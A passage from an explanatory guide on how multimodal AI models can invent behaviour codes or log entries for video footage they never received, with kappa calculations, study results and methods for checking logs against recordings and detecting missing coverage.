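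Regular timestamps may have a harmless cause. If the frames are 5 seconds apart, a model that copies their labels accurately will write only multiples of 5. The prompt may have asked for an entry every half minute, or the activity itself may be regular. In GDELT's longer table, one medicine's brand name appears almost every second from 19:43 to 20:09, which looks mechanical but could be accurate, because a logo can easily stay on screen throughout an advertisement. Invented entries can also have irregular times, as the JPMorgan logo did at 14:27 and 14:31. Odd patterns can help a person decide which entries to check first, but entries with ordinary-looking times need evidence from the footage just as much.

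## Behaviour coding from video

Researchers who study behaviour usually need codes rather than a free-form log. They decide in advance which behaviours count, write a rule for each one and record when it occurs. If a model does the coding, its fabrications look like any other values in the dataset. A reader who sees only the totals won't find an odd detail, such as a toy horse, that might raise doubts.

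### How human coders work

A coding scheme, or codebook, defines each behaviour precisely enough that two people would recognise the same instances. For the invented play session, it might define "handles a toy" as any contact between the child's hand and a toy. Coders mark when each instance starts and ends, or divide the recording into fixed intervals and mark the behaviour as present or absent in each one. An interval scheme also needs a rule for whether brief contact counts as present or contact must last the whole interval.

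Some schemes break the judgement into steps. *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026) describes one for sessions in which an examiner plays and talks with a young child. Coders answer a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a six-minute segment, and their answers determine a score from 0 to 5. Before coding alone, they had to reach a set level of agreement on three videos in a row.

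A second person normally codes some or all of the recordings without seeing the first person's codes. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two researchers each coded the same 100 AI-generated videos, with timestamps. The analysis used one set of codes, and the other served only to measure agreement.

### Why the task invites fabrication

A coding scheme gives the model expectations about the video because it is in effect a long list of questions that name specific behaviours. In Chen and colleagues' sports clips, Tarsier2 was much more likely to report an outcome missing from the clip when a question named that outcome.

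The output format makes the problem worse. A table of ten-second intervals for a 20-minute session has 120 cells, and every cell needs a code. A model writing a log can stop at 1:50, but one filling in the table would have to leave 109 cells empty. Unless the scheme includes a code for missing footage, the only valid answers are "present" and "absent".

Researchers often enforce the format in software. In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) restricted six models to the permitted codes and note that a valid answer does not rule out a failure in processing the input. In *Can Multimodal LLMs 'See' Science Instruction?*, a study of science lessons, Shen, He and colleagues (2026) gave models one retry after a reply in the wrong format. They counted replies that still did not fit as failures and left them out of the accuracy figures. Under such a rule, a model could earn a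 point by guessing but not by explaining in plain words that it had no footage.

The prompt can also ask for a guess outright. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, Azizian, Honarmand and colleagues (2025) told their models to give a best assessment even when a video did not clearly show a behaviour, because the next step in their method needed a value for every feature. But the resulting scores look the same whether or not the model had evidence for them.

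*An autonomous AI agent for universal behavior analysis* (Aljović, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes BehaveAgent, which samples frames from a video, names the experiment and lists what to measure before it analyses the behaviour. Given an unlabelled video of a mouse with two objects, it correctly identified an object recognition test and planned to measure how long the mouse investigated each object. Identifying the experiment helps the agent choose what to track. It also supplies a standard account of how such an experiment goes, which a model could rely on if the later footage were missing.

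### Cohen's kappa

Two coders who guess will agree some of the time, so a raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each code, the share of intervals to which one coder gave that code is multiplied by the other coder's share, and *p*ₑ is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

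Suppose the child handles a toy in 108 of the 120 intervals, or 90 per cent. The model receives only the first 110 seconds and codes those 11 intervals correctly. It guesses the other 109 at the base rate, writing "present" at random 90 per cent of the time. A guess matches the human code if both are "present" (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are "absent" (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so on average 82 per cent of the guesses are right.

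The expected number of matches is 11 + 0.82 × 109, or about 100.4 out of 120, which is a raw agreement of about 84 per cent. Chance alone would give 82 per cent, so kappa is only (0.837 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.09.

This kappa equals the coverage, 11 intervals out of 120. If a model codes a share *c* of the session perfectly and guesses the rest at the base rate, the observed agreement is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ₑ, and the formula for kappa reduces to *c*. The match depends on the model coding the opening perfectly and guessing at random afterwards, and on the behaviour being equally common throughout, so researchers cannot infer coverage from a real kappa. With only 12 absences in the session, chance could also easily bring the kappa from a single run near 0 or near 0.2.

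Raw agreement is even higher if the model fills in the more common code for every missing interval. If the behaviour is absent in one of the first 11 intervals and the model writes "present" for all 109 missing ones, raw agreement rises to 91 per cent, but kappa is still only 0.14.

The total can also be right. The model that guesses at the base rate would correctly report that the child handled toys about 90 per cent of the time, although it had evidence for less than a tenth of the session.

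A low kappa does not prove that a model lacked evidence. In *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, GPT-4o and a human coder agreed on 83.7 per cent of comments about whether the writer reported a health benefit, with a kappa of 0.30. About 90 per cent of the comments did report one. The model had the text of each comment, so the low value came from ordinary disagreements about a very common category. (It is higher than 0.09 because the two sets of codes imply a chance agreement of about 77 per cent, rather than 82.)

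Agreement between human coders is a standard for judging a model, but it varies by behaviour. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Rat Social and Aggressive Behavior Classification*, two sets of frame-by-frame human codes had a kappa of 0.93 for broad categories and 0.89 for subtypes of aggression. Kappa was 0.92 for biting but only 0.43 for chasing. A model with a kappa of 0.4 would be close to the human level on chasing and far below it on biting.

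### Early and late parts of a session

Splitting the session makes the missing coverage much easier to find. The table continues the worked example, with random guesses after the first 110 seconds.

| Part of the session | Intervals | Expected raw agreement | Expected kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 120 | 84% | 0.09 |
| First half | 60 | 85% | 0.18 |
| Second half | 60 | 82% | 0 |
| First 110 seconds | 11 | 100% | 1 |
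| Everything after that | 109 | 82% | 0 |

Raw agreement is nearly the same in both halves, but kappa falls to zero in the second. Kappa can be 1 for the opening only if there is at least one interval there in which the child does not handle a toy. If the child handles a toy in all 11 intervals and the model codes them all correctly, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 100 per cent, so kappa is undefined.

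A middling kappa for the whole session is more misleading than a very low one. A model that codes the first half perfectly and guesses the rest would have an overall kappa of about 0.5, and so would a model that is moderately accurate throughout. Calculating kappa separately for each half would distinguish them, because the first model would score 1 and then 0, while the second would score about 0.5 on both.

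The second half of this session has only about six absences, too few for a reliable figure, but researchers can pool the late parts of many sessions. They also need a second human to code the same footage for comparison, because a late drop could have other causes, such as a child wandering out of the picture.

None of this is possible if the model gives one rating for the whole session. A model with 110 seconds of footage and a model with all 20 minutes would both correctly answer yes when asked whether the child handles toys for most of the session. If the opening resembles the rest, the model's rating will agree with the human rating no matter how little of the recording the model received.

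### Agreement when models receive the video

In *Toward video-LLM driven workflow for behavioral segmentation and scoring in mice*, Fong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on six-second clips of mice that had learned to reach for a drop of water. The models coded whether the mouse in each clip got the water and drank it.

The reach is too fast for Gemini's default sampling. The camera recorded 54 frames per second, so Gemini would receive about six of the 324 frames in a clip played at normal speed. The researchers slowed the clips to one frame per second, which stretched six seconds to more than five minutes and gave Gemini every frame. When the clips played at two frames per second, average accuracy was about the same, but accuracy varied more between sessions. At six frames per second and above, average accuracy was significantly lower.

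Two human scorers agreed with each other with a kappa of about 0.7 for healthy mice and for mice long after a stroke, and 0.83 for mice soon after a stroke. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with the more experienced scorer averaged 0.43 and varied widely between sessions. On sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, Qwen3-VL-30B was right 71 per cent of the time and Gemini 67 per cent, though the paper's abstract gives 67 per cent for Qwen and 74 per cent for Gemini. Two smaller models did no better than chance.

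Gemini also wrote a timeline of events for 1,058 clips, with about five descriptions in each. An expert judged all the descriptions correct in 549 clips, or 52 per cent. The expert could see Gemini's answers while judging, which may have made doubtful ones easier to accept.

Azizian and colleagues' study is closer to the invented play session. It used 50 home videos from YouTube, which averaged just under three minutes and showed children aged one to seven. Half the children had an autism diagnosis, according to their parents. Seven Gemini models scored each child from 0 to 3 on features such as eye contact and unusual speech, and a statistical classifier used some of the scores to predict the diagnosis.

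With the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the classifier was right for about 90 per cent of the children. Agreement on the features was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a weighted kappa of 0.56 with clinicians, close to the 0.58 that clinicians had with each other. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 0 and 1. The 0.56 is an average, and agreement varied widely between features.

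| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Pro and clinicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive language (two items) | 0.77–0.78 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Eye contact | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Social overtures | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Shares excitement | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Stereotyped interests and actions | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Repetitive actions can be brief and scattered through a video, which may explain the last row. But the paper gives the same pair of figures for one of its speech items, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. For aggression, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave every child a 0, so the researchers could not calculate a kappa. Most of those zeros may well be correct, but a model that never checked for aggression would also give every child a 0.

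Video length had almost no correlation with agreement (−0.03). This is weak evidence about a 20-minute session because the videos were too short. With only one score per feature for a whole video, minutes the model didn't process could also go unnoticed.

Shen and colleagues asked models to sort 113 clips from science lessons by the teacher's main purpose. The options were framing a big idea, eliciting students' ideas, helping them make sense of an activity, and pressing them for explanations. The best model, InternVL3-78B, was right 53.6 per cent of the time with frames and a transcript, and 46.4 per cent with the transcript alone. Always choosing the most common purpose would have scored about 33 per cent.

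These results have no human agreement figure for comparison, because the two researchers who coded the clips settled each label by discussion. InternVL3's scores for the four purposes average about 39 per cent when weighted by the number of clips, which is lower than its overall score. The overall score may be higher because any valid label was counted as correct when a clip had more than one.

The models received at most 30 frames from each clip, apparently spread over its whole length. In a ten-minute clip, the longest in the set, the frames would be about 20 seconds apart, and the models would have only the transcript for what happened in between.

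### Codes for evidence the model lacked

In both animal and child studies, models have sometimes gone on coding after losing part of their evidence. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed to process the sound in Azizian and colleagues' videos, although the files contained it. Its reasoning summaries included the statement that speech could not be assessed at all without sound. The classifier still received a full set of scores, and it labelled more than half the children without autism as autistic. The researchers learned of the fault from the reasoning summaries, and someone with only the scores would not have had that warning.

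They also removed the sound on purpose, and accuracy fell from 90 to 69 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 80 to 54 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models might have inferred something about speech from faces and gestures, but they must have guessed much of what they entered about it.

In the mouse study, Qwen3-VL-30B lost accuracy when the researchers blurred the animal's snout and mouth. When they showed it only that region, it coded every trial as a failure. The two smaller models were heavily biased towards "failure" even with the full picture. A model can assign a default code like this without observing the trial, and it would still produce high raw agreement in a session where most trials are failures.

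Running the model again would not expose a default. When Azizian and colleagues ran each model five times, the three best models' scores agreed across runs with weighted kappas of 0.92 to almost 1, far higher than the agreement between human raters. The repeated scores were not always consistent with the model's own reasoning. For one two-year-old, Gemini 2.5 Flash concluded there were no signs of autism, yet in all five runs it gave the most severe score for how the child initiated social contact.

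### Coding from transcripts and sound

Some studies give the model words but no images. Their results show how well a model can code behaviour from words alone, and which codes lose the most accuracy without the rest of the evidence.

In *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored kindergarten lessons in Hong Kong on ten dimensions of teaching, each from 1 to 7. Human raters watched the videos, but GPT-5 received only transcripts. Across all scores for 71 observations of 15 to 20 minutes, the weighted kappa between GPT-5 and the humans was 0.68, which the researchers regard as acceptable for this scale. But the correlations within single dimensions were weak. The table shows five of them.

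| Dimension | Human average | GPT-5 average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive climate | 5.4 | 4.3 | 0.44 |
| Quality of feedback | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| Concept development | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| Negative climate (7 = least negative) | 7.0 | 5.9 | 0.09 |
| Productivity | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.03 |

GPT-5's average productivity score was right, but its scores barely distinguished one lesson from another. Correct averages can also produce the high overall kappa. Some dimensions get high scores in nearly every lesson and others get low ones, so a rater who knows the usual level of each dimension will agree with the humans fairly well without reading any transcript. If the weights are quadratic, as is common, the published averages and spreads imply a kappa of about 0.69 for a rater who gave every lesson GPT-5's average score on each dimension. GPT-5 could have learned the usual levels from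 the 16 transcripts that the researchers used to calibrate it, which came with the human scores.

The scores diverged most in classroom organisation, which covers behaviour management, productivity and how the teacher runs activities. Fong, Xiang and colleagues attribute this to quick, nonverbal exchanges that a transcript does not capture. GPT-5 also scored emotional support lower than the human raters did, perhaps because the raters could consider faces and tone of voice.

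Prescott and colleagues tested open models on 326 six-minute segments of children talking with an examiner. The models answered the same chain of questions as the human coders, but from transcripts, sound or both. For a score of how well the child kept up an exchange on one topic, the best result, averaged over the possible outcomes, was 37.9 per cent with four labelled examples in the prompt, compared with 14.3 per cent by chance. Without examples, the best result from transcripts was 33.6 per cent. For unusual or repetitive speech, the best result was 26.3 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance.

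Transcripts that identified the speaker helped in most comparisons, but sound did not. Given the recordings without transcripts, the model Gemma 4 12B scored 16.7 per cent on unusual speech, the same score it would get by giving every segment the same code.

The errors also went in both directions. On one question, Gemma reported unusual speech in 21 of 28 segments where the human coder had found none. On another, about linked answers on one topic, it answered no in 21 of 22 cases and missed every case where the right answer was yes, so naming a behaviour in a coding scheme does not always make a model report it.

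These studies used different recordings and schemes, so they cannot show what the picture itself adds. Pipal and colleagues tested this by giving six open models the same videos in several forms. They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances missed codes against false ones, counts common and rare categories equally, and has a maximum of 1. On seven features of German news videos from TikTok, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.77 with video and between 0.52 and 0.80 with text extracted from it. Three models did better with text and three with video.

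The researchers also selected only hateful videos in which the hateful part began within the first 120 seconds, because most of their inputs covered no more than that. Otherwise, a model could have missed the hateful part only because the input ended before it began, or guessed the right code without seeing it.

Even when each model was given its best practical input, 45 per cent of the models' estimates of how common a feature was differed from the human figure by more than 10 percentage points. Many totals were wrong even though the models had material from every video, whereas in the worked case the total was right even though most of the codes were guesses. The accuracy of the total and the agreement with human codes therefore need to be checked separately.

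### Invented codes and misread ones

Agreement figures count a misread code and an invented one as the same disagreement, so only the design of a study can separate them.

Gemini received every frame of the slowed mouse clips, so missing footage is unlikely to have caused its errors. If it reported a spill that never happened, it may have misread a splash or added an event that fits the usual course of a trial. Fong, Hu and colleagues report only whether each description was right, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

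The researchers also tested Gemini on 20 videos of rats pressing a lever. It found 27 of 40 presses from instructions alone and 32 after they added example images. An event Gemini reported counted as a detection only if it overlapped a human-coded press by at least two frames. The scoring excluded all other events, so an invented press with no real one nearby would not lower the detection rate. Counting the unmatched events per minute of video would have measured false reports directly, but it would not have separated inventions from misreadings.

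Shen and colleagues came closer, because their models had to support each code with a quotation or a time. Two raters judged 60 answers on whether the evidence fitted the code, was sufficient and was specific. GPT-4o's evidence scored higher on average than InternVL3's, although InternVL3 chose the right code more often. In one answer, a model chose the right code but cited only that the teacher asked students to explain, which does not distinguish pressing for an explanation from eliciting ideas. The criteria do not cover whether the cited event happened, so a specific and relevant invention could score well, though anyone who has the cited time can check the footage.

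Prescott and colleagues could trace individual errors because they read the model's reasons and listened to the recordings. When a child exclaimed "A cookie!", the speech recogniser wrote "I'm cookie", and Gemma treated this as an unusual way for the child to refer to themselves. In other segments, the transcript was adequate, but Gemma classed ordinary remarks about a task as unusual speech. The first error came from the input and the others from applying the rule, and in both cases the model had some words to work from. The classroom study compared only scores, and Azizian and colleagues' scores had no times attached, so neither study lets readers trace errors this way across a whole set of codes.

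No published study appears to have directly measured invented behaviour codes by withholding a known part of a recording and counting the codes a model assigned to it. The closest is *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (2025), which flags any behaviour in a model's answer that is absent from the video or the reference answer, and counts these separately from invented objects. It uses questions about videos rather than a coding scheme, and its count would also include misreadings, such as the throw at 0:35 in the invented log.

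## Checking a model's account against the footage

Measuring agreement requires a second set of codes, but anyone who has the recording can check a log against it directly. This is slow because the checker has to find the right stretch of video for each entry, and an entry may be partly true and partly false.

### One claim at a time

An entry is easier to check if the checker first splits it into claims that can be true or false on their own. The invented entry for 9:35, in which the child feeds a toy horse from the cup, contains at least four: there is a toy horse, the child has the cup, the child feeds the horse, and this happens at 9:35. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to do the splitting. The prompt requires each fact to describe one directly observable property, so a sentence about an object,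 its colour and an action becomes three facts. Small words can add claims too. For example, "the child picks up the cup again" implies that the child picked it up before.

The checker then has to find the footage. A prompt in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) requires the model to end every factual sentence with a timestamp and the word "visual" or "audio". This gives the checker a place to start, but the model can invent the citation as easily as the event. The timestamp can also be wrong when the event is real. If the model cites 1:10 for the fall of the tower, which happens at 1:41, a checker who looks only at 1:10 would wrongly reject the event. It is better to search on either side of the stated time and judge the timing as a separate claim, using temporal intersection over union to score it.

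Each claim then gets one of three verdicts: the footage supports it, contradicts it, or doesn't settle it. The last verdict is for claims about things like a whisper too quiet to hear or a hand hidden behind the child's back. A supported claim can still be false if someone has reused old footage in a new context, as *MiniVer-V* (2026) points out in its instructions for checking short videos.

*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to 500 videos lasting from 4 seconds to 90 minutes. Five people marked each sentence of a model's description as correct, incorrect or unknown, and the majority decided. On average, 24 per cent of the sentences in a description by Gemini 3 Flash were wrong. For the worst of the five models, the average was 45 per cent. These figures leave out the unknown sentences, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But a researcher checking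 a log should count them, because otherwise a model could get a better score by writing things nobody can check.

Checking in detail finds errors that a quick reading misses. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had annotators correct 1,144 descriptions that six recent models wrote of short clips. Each description had a summary paragraph and a timeline divided into windows. When annotators accepted a summary without changes, they still rejected at least one window of its timeline in 35 per cent of cases. The timelines were two to three times as long as the summaries, so they also had more room for mistakes.

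The entry for 19:40 matches the footage, so even a perfect check would pass it. Only a record of what the model received can show that the model made the entry up.

### Scoring invention and omission

*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison by using detailed human descriptions in place of the footage. Its 500 clips average 26 seconds. GPT-4o receives the human description and the model's, and classifies each of the model's sentences as a summary, a visual description or an action. It also labels each sentence as supported, contradicted or left undetermined by the human description, and notes which line contains the evidence.

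Every unsupported sentence costs 1 point, whether it is contradicted or undetermined. Supported sentences cost nothing, except that each pair of actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. The score is the total cost as a percentage of the highest possible cost:

invention score = cost ÷ [(*n* − *d*) + 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 1)/2] × 100%

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *d* the number of supported actions. Suppose a model writes ten sentences and three are unsupported. If the other seven are visual descriptions, the highest possible cost is 10 and the score is 30 per cent. If they are six actions in the right order and one summary, the highest possible cost is 5.5 and the score is 55 per cent. So the score is not the share of sentences the model invented, although the paper at one point treats it that way.

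To measure omissions, Rawal and colleagues swap the two descriptions and check whether the model's text supports each human sentence. They need both scores because an empty answer invents nothing but omits everything. In the play session, a log that stopped at 1:50 would have a low invention score and a high omission score. The log that runs to 19:40 would probably score high on both, since it contains many inventions and few of the model's guesses would match what the child did.

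LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video with additional training, had an invention score of 45 per cent, where lower is better. That was almost as good as GPT-4o's 44, but its omission score was 85 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best invention score, 41 per cent, and an omission score of about 60 per cent. These models are now out of date. Across all 23 models in the study, those with higher invention scores also tended to have higher omission scores (a correlation of 0.65).

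The method depends on how complete the human description is, because a true detail in the model's account is penalized as much as an invented one if the person left it out. Rawal and colleagues' descriptions average 477 words. At the same density, a description of the 20-minute play session would need about 22,000 words. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by having people compare the model's sentences with the video itself, but their method doesn't measure omissions.

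### An audit of Gemini's video search

Gemini can also search for YouTube videos and cite them as evidence for its answers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, April 2026) checked 11,943 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro, each paired with the one video it cited. The claims came from answers to about 2,100 medical, economic and general questions.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 each judged every claim. In the main audit, they received a speech-recognition transcript of each video and its title, description and upload date, but not the video itself. They also received the rest of Gemini's answer, but only to work out what words like "it" referred to.

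Depending on the subject, Gemini 3 Flash judged between 3.8 and 6.0 per cent of claims unsupported, Grok between 3.7 and 6.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 between 12.2 and 18.7 per cent. GPT-5.2's rate was higher mostly because it treated exaggeration more strictly. The three judges agreed on 87.7 per cent of the claims, but judges who rejected 5, 5 and 15 per cent of claims at random would still all agree on about 77 per cent.

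Two people labelled 203 of the claims to validate the judges. The judges agreed with one annotator on 80 to 90 per cent of claims and with the other on 90 to 95 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 51 claims in the second annotator's sample. The annotator agreed with 46 of those rejections and found no other claims that the model should have rejected. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent of the 49 claims they both labelled.

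Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had Gemini 3 Flash recheck 997 claims using the video as well as the text. About half of the claims had previously been judged unsupported. The number judged supported rose by about 125, equal to a quarter of that half. Some claims that failed the main audit were evidently about things visible on screen, so the audit's rates of unsupported claims are probably somewhat too high.

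Less than half of the failures were outright contradictions. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok classified 58 to 82 per cent of the failures as specific details, such as numbers and names, that appear nowhere in the text. GPT-5.2 classified most failures as overstatements. In one case, the share of autistic people in a certain group is 19 per cent in the video's transcript but about 14 per cent in Gemini's claim. In another, 40 per cent of cases of an eye cancer are attributed in the video to a faulty gene that can be inherited or acquired, but Gemini described all of those cases as inherited.

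Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suggest that Gemini adds precise details from what it learned in training. This is plausible, since a model trained on a subject can easily produce a figure that fits the sentence and makes the claim sound better researched. But the judges' instructions also favoured this result. Judges could accept reasonable summaries and inferences but had to mark missing numbers, colours and names as unverifiable, so a vague claim could pass where a precise one would fail.

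The audit cannot show whether Gemini invented a detail about the right video or cited the wrong video. Its method also works much better for lectures and news reports than for the play session, because a transcript of the session would contain almost nothing about what the child does with the blocks.

### Locating, observing and reasoning

Checking a model's claims against the footage finds errors but doesn't explain them. Some video systems first locate the relevant part of a recording, then observe what is in it, and then reason from that to an answer. Gong and colleagues traced errors to these steps by replacing one step's result with a known value and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

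The researchers used 2,522 questions about 227 videos, for which people had already marked where the evidence was. The median video lasts 26 minutes, and the median piece of evidence lasts only 10 seconds. To test how well each system located the evidence, the researchers gave it the marked stretch, a random stretch of the same length, the whole video, or the stretch it had chosen itself. Video-R1 has no separate step for locating evidence, so it has no result for the last condition.

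| Footage given to the system | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right stretch | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| The stretch the system chose | 34.1% | 35.9% | – |
| The whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| A random stretch | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

The stretch of video containing the evidence raised accuracy by 17 to 18 percentage points over a random stretch, but the stretches the systems chose themselves raised it by only about 5. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers made the right stretch up to eight times longer, provided it still included the evidence.

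To test how well models observe, Gong and colleagues kept the right stretch of video but removed half its frames or replaced them with frames from elsewhere in the same video. This lowered accuracy by about 5 points at most. They conclude that locating the right stretch is the main source of error, and that wrong evidence does much more harm than missing evidence.

The first conclusion needs qualifying, because all three systems still got more than half the questions wrong when they had the right stretch of video. The researchers did not replace the reasoning step, so those errors could come from observing or reasoning. The second conclusion has weaker support. Only Video-R1 did clearly worse when half the frames were replaced than when they were removed (41.2 against 47.2 per cent). For EVA and VideoMind, the two results were within half a percentage point.

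The same approach can help diagnose a wrong log entry. If a model puts the fall of the tower at 12:20, the researcher can send it only the footage from 1:30 to 1:50 and ask what happens. A correct answer suggests that the model had trouble finding the event in the full recording, or never received that part. A wrong answer points to a problem with observing or reasoning.

### How many entries to check

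A person could check all 40 entries in the invented log, but a large project may have thousands. If a share *p* of the entries is invented, one random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one invention is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of entries invented | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
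| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Short logs need fewer checks, because nobody checks the same entry twice. If 4 of 40 entries are invented, 21 checks are enough.

A log may contain invented entries even if 29 checks find none. If 5 per cent of its entries were invented, 29 checks would miss all of them 23 per cent of the time. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every invention, but some will match the footage by luck and others will be impossible to verify. If the checker can recognise only 80 per cent of inventions, then in a log where 10 per cent of entries are invented, only 8 per cent are detectable, and the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 36.

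Which entries someone checks matters as much as how many they check. Someone who checked only the first five entries in the invented log would find no fabrication, although seven eighths of the log is fabricated.

Random selection avoids this, but it can still leave gaps. Suppose the last tenth of a recording never reached the model and the entries are evenly spaced. Ten random checks would miss that tenth 35 per cent of the time. If the checker divides the recording into ten equal parts and picks one entry at random from each, one check is certain to land there. Checking several of the final entries is also worthwhile, because a single one can be a lucky guess, like the blocks going back in their box. (Calculating kappa by part of the session relies on the same idea.)

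Khedia and colleagues found that errors cluster even in very short clips. Among 250 descriptions with exactly four timeline windows, 107 had no rejected windows and 34 had all four rejected. If errors had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 54 and 4. One misreading can cause errors in several windows, though difficult clips and strict annotators could produce the same pattern. Either way, several checks in one place give less information than the same number spread out.

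When a check finds an invented entry, the checker can look for a cutoff where the account stops matching the footage. The checker tests the entry halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, then repeats. In a log of 40 entries, about five or six checks narrow it down. Checking a few neighbouring entries as well helps avoid mistaking a lucky guess for a good entry.

Checking the log's entries cannot reveal what the log left out. To find omissions, the checker should also pick random times in the video, watch half a minute from each, and write down what happens before looking at the log. Writing notes first helps with the other checks too, because people tend to accept what they have already been shown. In Khedia and colleagues' study, quality reviewers who could see the first annotator's work changed only 20 of 1,143 verdicts on the summaries, and the researchers warn against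 treating this as independent agreement.

### A second model as judge

A second model asked to check the log against the recording may miss most of the false entries. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with both picture and sound, found on average only 40 per cent of the false sentences in a description. GPT-5 mini found 33 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B 20 per cent. Models were also worse at judging their own descriptions than other models'. Gemini's combined score for finding false sentences and avoiding false alarms fell by nearly half when it judged its own work.

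In Khedia and colleagues' study, a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did little better than chance at identifying which descriptions people had accepted. The model listed the defects in each description, and the researchers tested whether the accepted descriptions had fewer. Given one accepted and one rejected description, choosing the one with fewer listed defects would be right about 56 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, which counted defects in both the summary and the timeline, while people judged only the summary.

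With long recordings, the judge may not receive the relevant footage either. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on video collections of up to 100 hours, and one of its methods gives them two frames from each of the 64 half-minute segments that best match the question. If the judge's upload of the play session also fails at 110 seconds, the judge has no evidence about the toy horse and may accept the first model's claim about it because it seems plausible in a play session.

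An automated checker can also reject nearly every answer. The one Gong and colleagues used did so on the longer set of videos, although it could tell systems apart on the videos it was designed for. Its results on the longer set hardly changed even when the right stretch of video raised accuracy by 17 points. The researchers suggest that the answers contained many claims and the checker had too few frames to confirm them all.

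In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) report that adding more judges may not help if some are unreliable. By contrast, Kim and colleagues report that combining several models reduced models' bias towards their own descriptions. Liu and Zhang also gave a weak judge extra training and found that better understanding of video was not enough to make its judgements reliable.

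Models that judge by comparing two texts have a better record. In *ARGUS*, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with people's about 91 per cent of the time, but it had an accurate human description to work from. When a log has no such description, a model is more useful for deciding which entries a person should check first. If a program sends the model a short clip around each entry and records the clip's start and end times, the model at least receives the footage it is supposed to judge.

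## Tests that change the video and watch the answer

To check a log against the footage, someone has to watch at least part of the recording. A researcher can do much of the same checking with less watching by changing the video and sending it again with the same prompt. A log entry that depends on a stretch of footage should change when that stretch changes. If someone replaces the last ten minutes of the play session and the log still has the child putting blocks in a box at 19:40, the entry didn't come from the footage.

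Ahmed and colleagues give an exact version of this for still images. A model ignores the image if the probability it gives to each possible answer stays the same whatever the image is. Asadi and colleagues suggest using this as a diagnostic, since a model whose outputs barely change when the image is removed is not basing them on the image.

Logs also differ from run to run, so it helps to send the unchanged video two or three times first to see how much they vary. If the answer stays the same after the video is edited, the changed footage may never have reached the model, or the model may have received it and ignored it. The second case is a false alarm for someone testing coverage, because the footage did reach the model.

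### The no-video control

The simplest test is to send the usual prompt with the same wording and settings but without the video. The researcher should keep any line that their software normally adds about an attachment. The model should answer that it has no video. If it returns a log, the prompt alone is enough to produce one.

The researcher can then compare this log with the one from the real recording and first check the entries that appear in both. A shared entry may still be accurate, because something like "The child picks up a block" could appear in almost any log of the session.

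Passing this test is only weak evidence that a model processed the whole video. A model may detect that an entire video is missing but fail to detect that the last 18 minutes are missing.

### Cutting the file at a known point

In this test, the researcher makes a copy of the recording that ends at 10:00, sends it to the model with the usual prompt and counts the entries after 10:00. Any such entry is wrong because the file contains no footage from those minutes, so nobody has to watch the recording to check. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea by removing the landing from sports clips.

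In the invented play session, only the first 110 seconds reach the model. If the same fault affects the ten-minute copy, the model receives the same 110 seconds and may write much the same log. Of the 35 invented entries in the original log, about 19 would come after 10:00 if they were evenly spaced. In that case, the researcher would learn that the model writes entries for times after the file ends, and that removing half the recording made little difference to the log.

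Testing shorter copies of the video can locate the cutoff. At about 100 tokens per second of video, the input token count would stay near 11,000 for copies of 10 minutes, 5 minutes and 2 minutes 30 seconds, then fall to about 7,500 for a copy of 75 seconds. The cutoff would then have to lie between 1:15 and 2:30, and a few more copies would narrow it down.

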